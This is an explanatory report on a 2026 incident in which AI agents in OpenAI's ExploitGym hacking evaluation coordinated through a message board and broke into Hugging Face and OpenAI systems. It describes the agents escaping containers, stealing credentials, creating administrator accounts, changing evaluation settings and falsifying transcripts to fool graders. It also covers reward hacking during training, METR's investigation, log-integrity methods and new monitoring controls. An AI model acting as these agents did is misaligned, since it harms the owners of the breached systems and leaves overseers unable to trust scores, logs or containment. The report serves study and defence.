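About 700 agents took part. METR looked at the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was affected.

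### Whether the agents wanted answers or the grader

In its first account, dated July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the grader worked. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

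| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the grader, and about 30 were mainly interested in solutions or records of attempts. METR did not have time to inspect these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's successful attempt might contain both an answer and clues about what the grader accepts. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. Some imagined that Hugging Face hosted part of the grader or the target programs, but METR reports no evidence that it did.

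METR's explanation of why so many agents joined is still the better one. Most already had a correct flag, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's first account was preliminary, published only a day after the company linked the breach to its own agents. Its August account moved closer to METR's by acknowledging that agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes this as the latest change in the story. But OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

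The difference affects what a lab should protect. If agents want the answers, a lab can stop them by storing the answers more securely. In July, the agents could already calculate the answers and wanted to know how the grader would treat them, so more secure storage would have made little difference.

### Inside OpenAI on July 19

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 13 they stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens and used it to make themselves administrators. They left key material in the store, and on July 19 agents in a separate test found it and regained administrator rights. These agents ran on a different internal model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the problem was not confined to that model. Their model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release.

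In other activity that day, agents broke out of a container and took control of the machine beneath it. OpenAI's accounts show that agents reached several kinds of asset:

| Asset reached | Boundary that failed | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that ran Artifactory | The kernel that the container shared with its host | Agents could move to connected systems |
| Administrator rights over Artifactory | Access to leftover keys in a part of the cache that needed no login | Agents went on to control a research cluster |
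| 956 stored secrets | Limits on the cloud credentials that agents had obtained | Agents obtained master keys for Artifactory and credentials for security monitoring software |
| The connections to a live test target | Separation between an agent and the container it was attacking | An agent controlled connections that other agents were using |

According to a further OpenAI statement, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI's August technical report does not mention the grading code. Retrieving the code breached confidentiality, and changing the settings breached integrity. It is not publicly known which graders the code belonged to or whether any scores changed as a result. METR's investigation covered events only up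 to July 13, so OpenAI is the only source for the events of July 19.

At 12:03 UTC that day, a security tool raised an alert about unusual requests linked to Artifactory. The agents kept running for more than five hours after the alert. At 17:34 one captured a flag, apparently with a genuine exploit, and three minutes later OpenAI's responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. In the first hours of July 20 they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed the connection. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs.

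### Tampering that training had rewarded

OpenAI trained the internal model in May and June, while agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The company later used a monitor to search the reasoning and actions from training, and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during part of a training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

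In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a specified value. The site had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator privileges, and used them to change the time. It could alter the site's record of when the post changed because the browser had more privileges than it needed. The agent received a positive reward, so training reinforced the behavior.

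The agent that copied a hidden software library was also rewarded. OpenAI has since published some of the agent's reasoning, which includes a question about whether there was a "grading integrity issue" and the conclusion "We just need solve. Fine." Both agents had found a security weakness that OpenAI did not know about, and the grader counted the result as a success.

OpenAI found that its models sometimes targeted graders directly to hide that they had obtained a flag by cheating. The models tried to alter their outputs or message logs, interfere with the evaluator's container, or print text meant to mislead the evaluator. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Most of the cheating it found was simpler, such as looking up an answer on a public website or in a project's history.

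This history makes it plausible that training contributed to the July attack, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without these rewards. OpenAI had also tuned its monitor to look for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, which would make it more likely to find examples but would not by itself explain why their rate rose during training. Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments is stronger evidence about the effect of training, because it included a comparison of that kind.

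### Persistence, shared access and peer pressure

OpenAI also blames impossible tasks and its models' reluctance to give up on them. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and the agents responsible for most of the incident had used an extremely large amount. Longer runs also give agents more time to come across the message board, so persistence is only part of the explanation.

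The instructions may have made matters worse. According to METR, the instructions told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. If a task was impossible, this left deceiving the grader as the only way to pass. The agents also had no reason to expect credit for stopping and reporting the problem.

The shared credential explains the first message board better than the second. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs on July 5 and 6, but two days later agents rebuilt the board using requests that didn't need one. Both boards depended on a service that many containers could read and write to. This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. Giving every container its own password would have made the messages easier to trace, but would not have stopped agents from reading one another's folder names.

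Once agents could communicate, they took on one another's goals. One agent paused because it recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Others refused, and at least one described the attack as "clearly unethical". METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and found no agent that tried to alert a human.

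The agents also ran without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. In tests after the incident, adding these could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. But a lab measuring a model's maximum hacking ability may not want instructions that make the model hold back, so it needs containment that works without them.

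### The missed warnings

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI is still reviewing how this happened.

On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. The test was supposed to stay inside its sandbox, but they may have thought that scanning a network was normal for a hacking test.

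In the July 5 investigation, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software that could run commands on the store, and concluded that agents had gained full control of it. The responders treated this as the compromise of one service. They blocked the known route, removed the shared credential, rebuilt Artifactory and reported the flaw to JFrog, its developer. OpenAI then let the tests resume, although agents could still use a store that had internet access.

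This repair left both the shared service and the agents' reasons for attacking in place. It would have been reasonable if the main problem had been a single flaw, but OpenAI was about to run tens of thousands of agents trained to keep looking for ways past obstacles, many of them on tasks with no solution. The agents needed only one more flaw to get back on the internet, and they did so within about a day of the tests' approval.

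OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the test. On June 27, people had already received an alert and identified its source, but decided to let the agents continue.

### Whether a published grader would have helped

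In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Engineers call this *Kerckhoffs's principle*, and Saltzer and Schroeder included the same idea among their design principles. A grader's design is its set of checks, and its key is whatever must stay secret for those checks to work, such as the flags or the value that generates them. ExploitGym as OpenAI ran it did not meet the principle, because both its design and its key were public.

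If OpenAI had told the agents exactly what its grader checked, those with a calculated flag could have submitted it and stopped. About 60 of METR's 100 agents would then have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face, but the scores would have been false. Passing the 198 unsolved tasks alone would have raised a model's score by 22 percentage points, and the calculated flags would have worked on the other tasks too.

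False passes are less dangerous in a test of hacking ability than in most other settings. A lab that overestimates a model's skill will probably add unnecessary safeguards, and a sudden pass on a task that no model had solved before should make evaluators suspicious. In training, however, the same passes would teach the model to calculate flags instead of finding vulnerabilities.

Kerckhoffs's principle calls for a grader that stays secure even when its design is public. To follow it, OpenAI could have had the grader make both checks described in the ExploitGym paper, generated a new secret for each run and published that design instead of a weak one. But the agents in July already thought the grader made both checks, and they responded by trying to deceive it. Publishing a strict design would have made their beliefs accurate, but agents on impossible tasks would still have had no honest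 way to pass.

A model judge also fits the principle poorly. Its main weaknesses come from how it interprets text, which engineers cannot change as easily as they could replace a leaked cipher key. An agent that knows the judge's instructions can shape its transcript to satisfy them. METR's results with o3, which cheated more where it could read the scoring function, weakly support this.

Keeping the grader's design secret gave OpenAI little protection. Agents used submitted runs to learn how the grader started, and on July 19 others retrieved private grading code. A lab should assume that a large group of agents will eventually discover much of a grader's design. It would probably do best to tell agents truthfully what counts as a pass, keep the flags secret, and give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI has said it is expanding its use of graders that reward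 such reports. Giving that credit in ExploitGym would require knowing which tasks are impossible, and so far its creators have only an estimate.

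## Logs, audits and outside investigation after the incident

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the July evaluations, so investigators had to reconstruct most of the agents' behaviour from logs. Because some agents had tried to falsify those logs, the investigators also had to work out how far to trust their evidence.

### Why a log is both evidence and a grader's input

A model judge may read a transcript to decide whether a run passes, and a person may read the same transcript weeks later to find out what the agent did. An agent that falsifies the transcript to get past the judge also misleads the person, even if the agent never considered that people might read it.

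METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied in the July incident showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. The agents that wrote down their reasons wanted to fool an automated grader, not humans. No such grader existed, but METR had to rely on the same transcripts in its investigation.

Using the same records for grading and investigation can also make them less reliable as evidence. If a lab feeds a record to a grader during training, agents may learn to write what the grader rewards. METR searched for agents that planned to disguise their chains of thought and found none, although many wanted to falsify the record of their actions. It suspects this is because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, but the agents may also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper. If METR's first explanation is right,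 keeping the agents' reasoning away from graders preserved some of the best evidence in the investigation.

### The altered transcripts

METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The boundary between the agents' containers and the surrounding virtual machines had failed, which let the agents reach the record of their own actions. As a result, some entries showed commands that had not run, or output that the commands had not produced.

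All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. There may be more, because the AI classifier that searched for false entries missed several cases METR knew about. METR also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. It argues that if some agents had falsified records without leaving a trace, it should also have found attempts between these two extremes. This is reasonable, but it depends on the classifier being able to notice those attempts.

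Agents also tried to change stored entries. METR saw many attempts up to July 13 but none that succeeded. Agents edited log files inside their own containers, but a different system had produced the transcripts METR received. Between July 13 and July 19, agents gained far more control over OpenAI's infrastructure, and METR could not rule out that some agents succeeded in changing stored entries during that period.

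OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That statement covers only attempts that OpenAI noticed, in a review that included millions of training and evaluation runs, and only the logs that reach a grader or monitor. METR's finding, by contrast, concerns the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, nearly all from agents that used the message board between July 7 and July 13.

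Both claims can be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different record from the one METR received. Or perhaps no grader or monitor read these transcripts at the time, since OpenAI's version of the ExploitGym grader checked only the flag and the monitors were off. OpenAI may also count a log as affected only if an agent changes a stored entry, and METR found no such changes either.

METR guessed that a model judge, if OpenAI used one, would have read the same transcripts METR did. If so, the judge would have seen the false entries, and OpenAI's statement would be true only in a narrow sense. Neither report settles this, although METR sent OpenAI a draft with the new findings a week before both reports came out. OpenAI's statement is therefore weak evidence that the transcripts were accurate.

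### Keeping a log that agents cannot rewrite

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that intruders can erase the record, so engineers collect log entries outside the sandbox, on a machine that the agent cannot reach. A recorder just outside the container would not have been safe in July, when agents broke into the surrounding virtual machine. A separate machine that relays the commands and results is safer, but it can record only the results that the sandbox sends back, which may be false.

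The entries then go into *append-only storage*, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones, including deletion, for a set period. An administrator can often switch that rule off, so the system also needs separate credentials. The account that writes entries should not be able to delete them, and research jobs should not be able to find the administrator's password. This precaution matters because on July 19 agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software.

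Responders can also destroy evidence. OpenAI took its compromised package store offline on July 5 and preserved its data before building a replacement. METR still saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and none of the messages agents had posted on the earlier board.

#### How a hash chain reveals later edits

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a secure function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same value. A *hash chain* uses this to link every log entry to the ones before it:

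$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th entry, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two texts end to end.

A toy version is easy to check by hand. Let $H$ be the remainder after dividing by 97, and let the chain start from $h_0 = 42$. The first digit of each entry is the run number, and the second is 0 for a fail or 1 for a pass. The first entry is 10, because run 1 failed. Joining 42 and 10 gives 4210, which leaves a remainder of 39, so $h_1 = 39$.

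| Event | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after a later edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 fails | 10 | 4210 → 39 | 10 | 4210 → 39 |
| Run 2 fails | 20 | 3920 → 40 | 21 | 3921 → 41 |
| Run 3 passes | 31 | 4031 → 54 | 31 | 4131 → 57 |

Suppose an auditor keeps a copy of the final hash, 54, on another system. An intruder later changes run 2 from a fail to a pass. The auditor recalculates the chain, gets 57 and knows that the log has changed. The auditor needs the separate copy because an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash and leave a chain that looks consistent.

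Suppose that run 2 fails but the agent tricks the recorder into writing a pass. The log contains 21 from the beginning, the auditor stores 57 as the final hash, and every later check succeeds. The chain proves only that the entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it. It also does not reveal events that nobody logged.

A hash chain would not have flagged any of METR's 96 transcripts, because their false entries were false when written. It could have helped METR determine whether agents edited stored transcripts after July 13, which METR had to leave open. It could also have protected the copy of the message board that METR received. OpenAI made that copy on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of the package store to change or delete messages.

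Anyone could post on the agents' message board under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to use *digital signatures*, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had shared public keys and signed 429 messages, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. An auditor could use signatures to check which system wrote a log entry, but not whether the entry is accurate, because a system that receives false information would still sign it.

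### Comparing independent records

An auditor needs a second record of the same event, one the agent did not control, to catch a log entry that was false from the start. Alibaba's engineers used this method to trace cryptocurrency mining to agents, matching firewall alerts with training records.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two investigations by comparing what each had found. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. One shared credential could have been a coincidence, since some Hugging Face credentials were already public, but all of these matches together were much harder to explain as coincidence.

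METR checked how much of the agents' activity it was missing. During its second visit to OpenAI, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

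OpenAI responded with a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first, and METR repeated the test. It traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them, and found the likely sources of six more. With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be from about 86 to 97%. This is strong evidence that the transcripts are nearly complete for the main message board, but little evidence about whether they are accurate. METR also found some communication outside that board, which this test could not measure.

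The comparison also showed gaps in individual transcripts. Containers sometimes reset, which erased the agent's recent history from both its memory and its transcript. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Two of the sampled messages came from one of these gaps. They remained on the board, and the agent that had posted them expressed confusion at finding messages it had no record of sending.

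The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the date and time. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the typical error may be larger for actions further from a known time. Logging an accurate time for every entry would have made the estimates unnecessary and the order of events more certain.

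### Auditing the graders themselves

A complete, unaltered log can still contain scores from a grader that did not work as intended. Auditors can check for this by regrading old submissions, comparing the grader's settings with an approved copy, and inspecting what information the grader received. For example, if a protected copy of the approved settings had been kept, auditors could have used it to identify which scores were suspect after the agents changed evaluation settings on July 19.

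OpenAI had earlier built a system to detect whether training had used models' chains of thought (CoT), and run it over past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some graders, which were language models whose scores contributed to the reward, had been reading chains of thought by accident rather than through tampering.

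The mistake matters because, as with penalties for visible cheating, training could teach a model to leave a bad motive out of its reasoning without removing the motive.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's RL training or only of the part in which the error occurred. The review does not give the total number of runs, and notes that OpenAI treats the scale of its RL training as commercially sensitive. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

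OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm. Giving the grader access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores. A measure of *monitorability* (how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning) stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In other experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought and found no change in various properties of the reasoning.

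Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still saw about a 3% chance that the training had taught models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying matters.

The remaining concern is that a rare effect could still matter. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and loses reward each time. That is $1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$ of all runs, or 15 in a million. (The review misplaces a decimal point and gives a figure ten times as high.) The monitorability measure might not change, but over a very large amount of training the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals. Comparing the graders' scores might also miss this. If two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree on 3% of runs because their prompts differ slightly,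 a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found OpenAI's post very reasonable if the undisclosed evidence was as good as the company implied, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspected selective reporting. Before publication, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, which improved the public evidence. Some statements still rested on information that OpenAI would not share.

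Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding a separate, smaller error that had also affected Opus 4.6. Labs could prevent repeats by running a detector like OpenAI's before each training job, when they can still fix the grader's inputs without discarding any training.

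### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR carried out the outside investigation of the July incident. It resembled an audit, with agreed questions, access to the company's records and a published report. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from July 29 to July 31, then invited the investigators back for two days each on August 5 and August 15.

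The extra visits changed the findings. METR learned of the altered transcripts only on the third visit. It had searched for deception on both earlier visits, and on the second it searched all of the roughly 285 transcripts it then had. If the investigation had ended as planned, METR would have reported on a small part of the activity without knowing that some of the records had been altered.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned repairs.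 OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings of its own investigation.

Shortly before the work began, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it, which makes it possible to compare what METR wanted with what it got:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
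|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
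| For the most thorough work, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site over less than three weeks, plus writing and revision |

The investigators therefore had good evidence of how the agents behaved, but could not test what had caused that behaviour. For instance, they could not put the main model in a similar situation to see whether it attacked again or whether clearer instructions would have stopped it.

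#### AI agents as auditors

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR took no payment for the investigation.

The analysis agents made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face project, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case. The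 second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators checked selected passages themselves, so the individual examples they verified are well supported. Totals, such as the count of 700 agents in the attack, depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. Having another developer's model classify the same transcripts would help show how much those totals depend on Sol.

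METR says that people with enough time would have made fewer errors than AI did, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. With more time, people could have checked more random samples and used them to estimate the error rate in the totals.

#### Redactions and independence

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained over 100 direct quotations from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. The public version also omits figures about how the models were trained and how often containers reset.

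Companies had set similar terms before. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of the open model gpt-oss-120b under a nondisclosure agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its public post. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. Marking redactions helps readers only if the reviewer has seen the redacted text and can object to its removal. In the July investigation, METR could warn readers at the top of its report if OpenAI had removed something important and the two could not agree on how to describe the omission.

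Some readers thought the terms too restrictive for the report to count as independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and the AI that read it, and could remove text. It could also refuse to invite the investigators next time, which might make them reluctant to criticise it. These critics compared the arrangement unfavourably with transport accident investigations, where a public body can demand evidence. They also objected to relying on a model that had taken part in the attack, since the method would fail if such models were deliberately protecting one another.

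METR acknowledged part of this criticism in its report. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these concerns had influenced "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its "substantive claims and conclusions". It also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

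Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's control did not suppress unwelcome findings. METR published the altered transcripts and disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives. One of the investigators published a personal essay that week, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. These examples cannot show which questions METR might have pursued if it had chosen the scope, or what it might have written if it had not needed OpenAI's future cooperation.

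## How labs, standards and law responded, August to December 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI began describing how it was rebuilding its systems for training and testing models. Most of the changes address a specific failure from the spring or summer. Anthropic checked its own evaluations and found smaller incidents, and by autumn regulators were questioning both companies. The rules those regulators could use focus far more on stolen model weights than on graders.

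### Sandboxes, networks and shared services

On July 19, agents broke out of a container through the kernel it shared with its host. The next day, OpenAI required every job in its research container service to run in a microVM, which has its own kernel. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the requirement for stronger isolation to any software an agent could compromise through its output. OpenAI does not name graders, but many fit that description because test runners and model judges process agents' output.

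MicroVMs alone would not have kept the July agents off the internet. On July 9, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package store, which those controls allowed it to access.

OpenAI now limits which internal and external systems an agent can reach during high-risk work, with one layer of network control at the sandbox and another in the cluster that hosts it. It has also tried to stop agents from changing these limits. On July 19, agents with stolen credentials had created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed part of its container system to internet traffic.

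Two layers help only if one stolen credential cannot switch off both. On July 19 the agents had administrator rights over a whole cluster, so engineers need to control the outer layer from an account that nothing inside the cluster can use. OpenAI calls the layers independent but does not say who administers them.

The container service no longer includes the package store, which agents had used to reach the internet and leave messages. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk jobs can reach.

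A web cache remains available, but high-risk jobs may use it only for specific workflows, and other jobs need case-by-case approval to fetch live pages. On May 26, agents misused an earlier version of this arrangement by sending requests through the cache to write to Hugging Face accounts whose credentials had leaked. The cache's limits on outbound requests failed, and the agents built a relay on Hugging Face that gave them wider access to the web. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack. A cache that returns only stored copies would block this route, but fetching live pages still requires outbound requests.

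### Alarms and the power to stop a run

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate job needs, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Agents created administrator accounts in the package store on June 26, and responders first found evidence of one of these accounts on July 5. A good tripwire could shorten such a delay with few false alarms.

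In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that are more expensive to run. These read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

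On July 19, responders began stopping the tests more than five hours after the first alert. The new rule would have required a pause about five hours earlier, if the alert had paged staff at once. It would also have required a pause on June 27, because the alarm was real. Staff correctly identified what the agents were doing that day but let the test continue. However, the 30 minutes begin only when the system detects something, so the target does not limit how long an agent can go undetected.

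In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI had widened its monitoring in August. The system must now cover all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, it must also cover all other tool use.

What happens to a training run after the monitor flags it is less clear. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by the blogger thezvi, asked whether OpenAI would discard the flagged run and continue training on the rest. Doing so could favour hidden cheating, as penalties can. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still "need ironing out" and that the company was trying to be careful about such effects.

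OpenAI also plans to use reward models throughout RL to discourage unsafe behaviour. These are additional graders and would need the same protection as the others.

After an alert, staff need to be able to stop the right jobs. By July 23, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but they later found another version of the model and shut it down on July 29. The company is developing a tool to halt evaluations by job, agent type or task, and a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

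The last part of OpenAI's plan covers escalation, because the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not heard about the message board. The company intends to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised contact between separate runs, and who may pause or restart the work.

### What was finished, and the cost

OpenAI's technical report lists most of these measures under the heading "Changes made", but much of the text describes work in progress:

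| Control | Earlier failure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Agents escaped through a shared kernel | Required for high-risk and untrusted code |
| Two network layers | Agents got out through a service they were allowed to reach | In place for high-risk jobs; wider restrictions under way |
| Fewer shared services | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through the package store | Package store removed; work on other services under way |
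| Tripwires and extra sensors | Unauthorised administrator accounts went unnoticed for days | Under way |
| Paging and a 30-minute decision | Tests ran for five hours after an alert | In use; automatic shutdown still in development |
| Shutdown by job, agent type or task | Staff overlooked a version of the model | In development |
| Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own agents | Agents found weaknesses before staff did | First assessments under way |
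| Rules for escalating misbehaviour | Warnings did not reach the leaders who needed them | In development |

The plan has no separate entry for graders. It mentions them mainly as something that models exploit, and does not set out who may read a grader's code or change an evaluation's settings. On July 19, agents had retrieved private grading code and changed settings. Stronger sandboxes and networks make this harder to repeat, but a lab also needs to limit access to those files for agents and staff already inside the boundary.

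The changes slowed OpenAI's research. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed the jobs one by one. For two weeks, it paused RL training on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a larger run for future versions of Astra resumed on August 28, but some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1.

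Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so a lab that runs monitored agents on 1,000 processors needs about 200 more for the monitors. The percentage varies considerably between jobs. OpenAI has not given a figure for the delays.

Some of this cost came from preparing for Astra rather than from the attack. On August 7, OpenAI suspected that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's position that it was raising its standards as models improved, not simply reacting to the breach.

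thezvi welcomed the pauses as expensive and therefore credible. But he objected that OpenAI treats alignment, monitoring and security as three safeguards of the same kind. In his view, monitoring and security only limit the damage when alignment fails, and sufficiently capable misaligned models will eventually get past both. For grading, though, the two lesser safeguards have a value of their own, since an accurate score requires an intact grader even if the model is well behaved.

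### Production instructions and the hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. It ran the test with a short, generic system prompt of the kind it uses for research models, and also with the system prompt and harness from its products. With the product set-up, the rate of attacks could fall to less than 1% of its original level.

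OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It does not give the rates or the number of runs, and its wording, "can drop", does not make clear how typical the result was. The report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Because the prompt and the harness changed together, the result does not show which of them mattered.

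UK AISI's tests of Astra make it more believable that instructions can have a large effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulations in which Astra faced a difficult hacking task and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When only the wording was changed, to rule it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

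In 2025, METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. That result is not directly comparable with UK AISI's, because METR measured cheating on the task and UK AISI measured attacks on outsiders. Newer models may also have learned to follow limits on their scope more closely.

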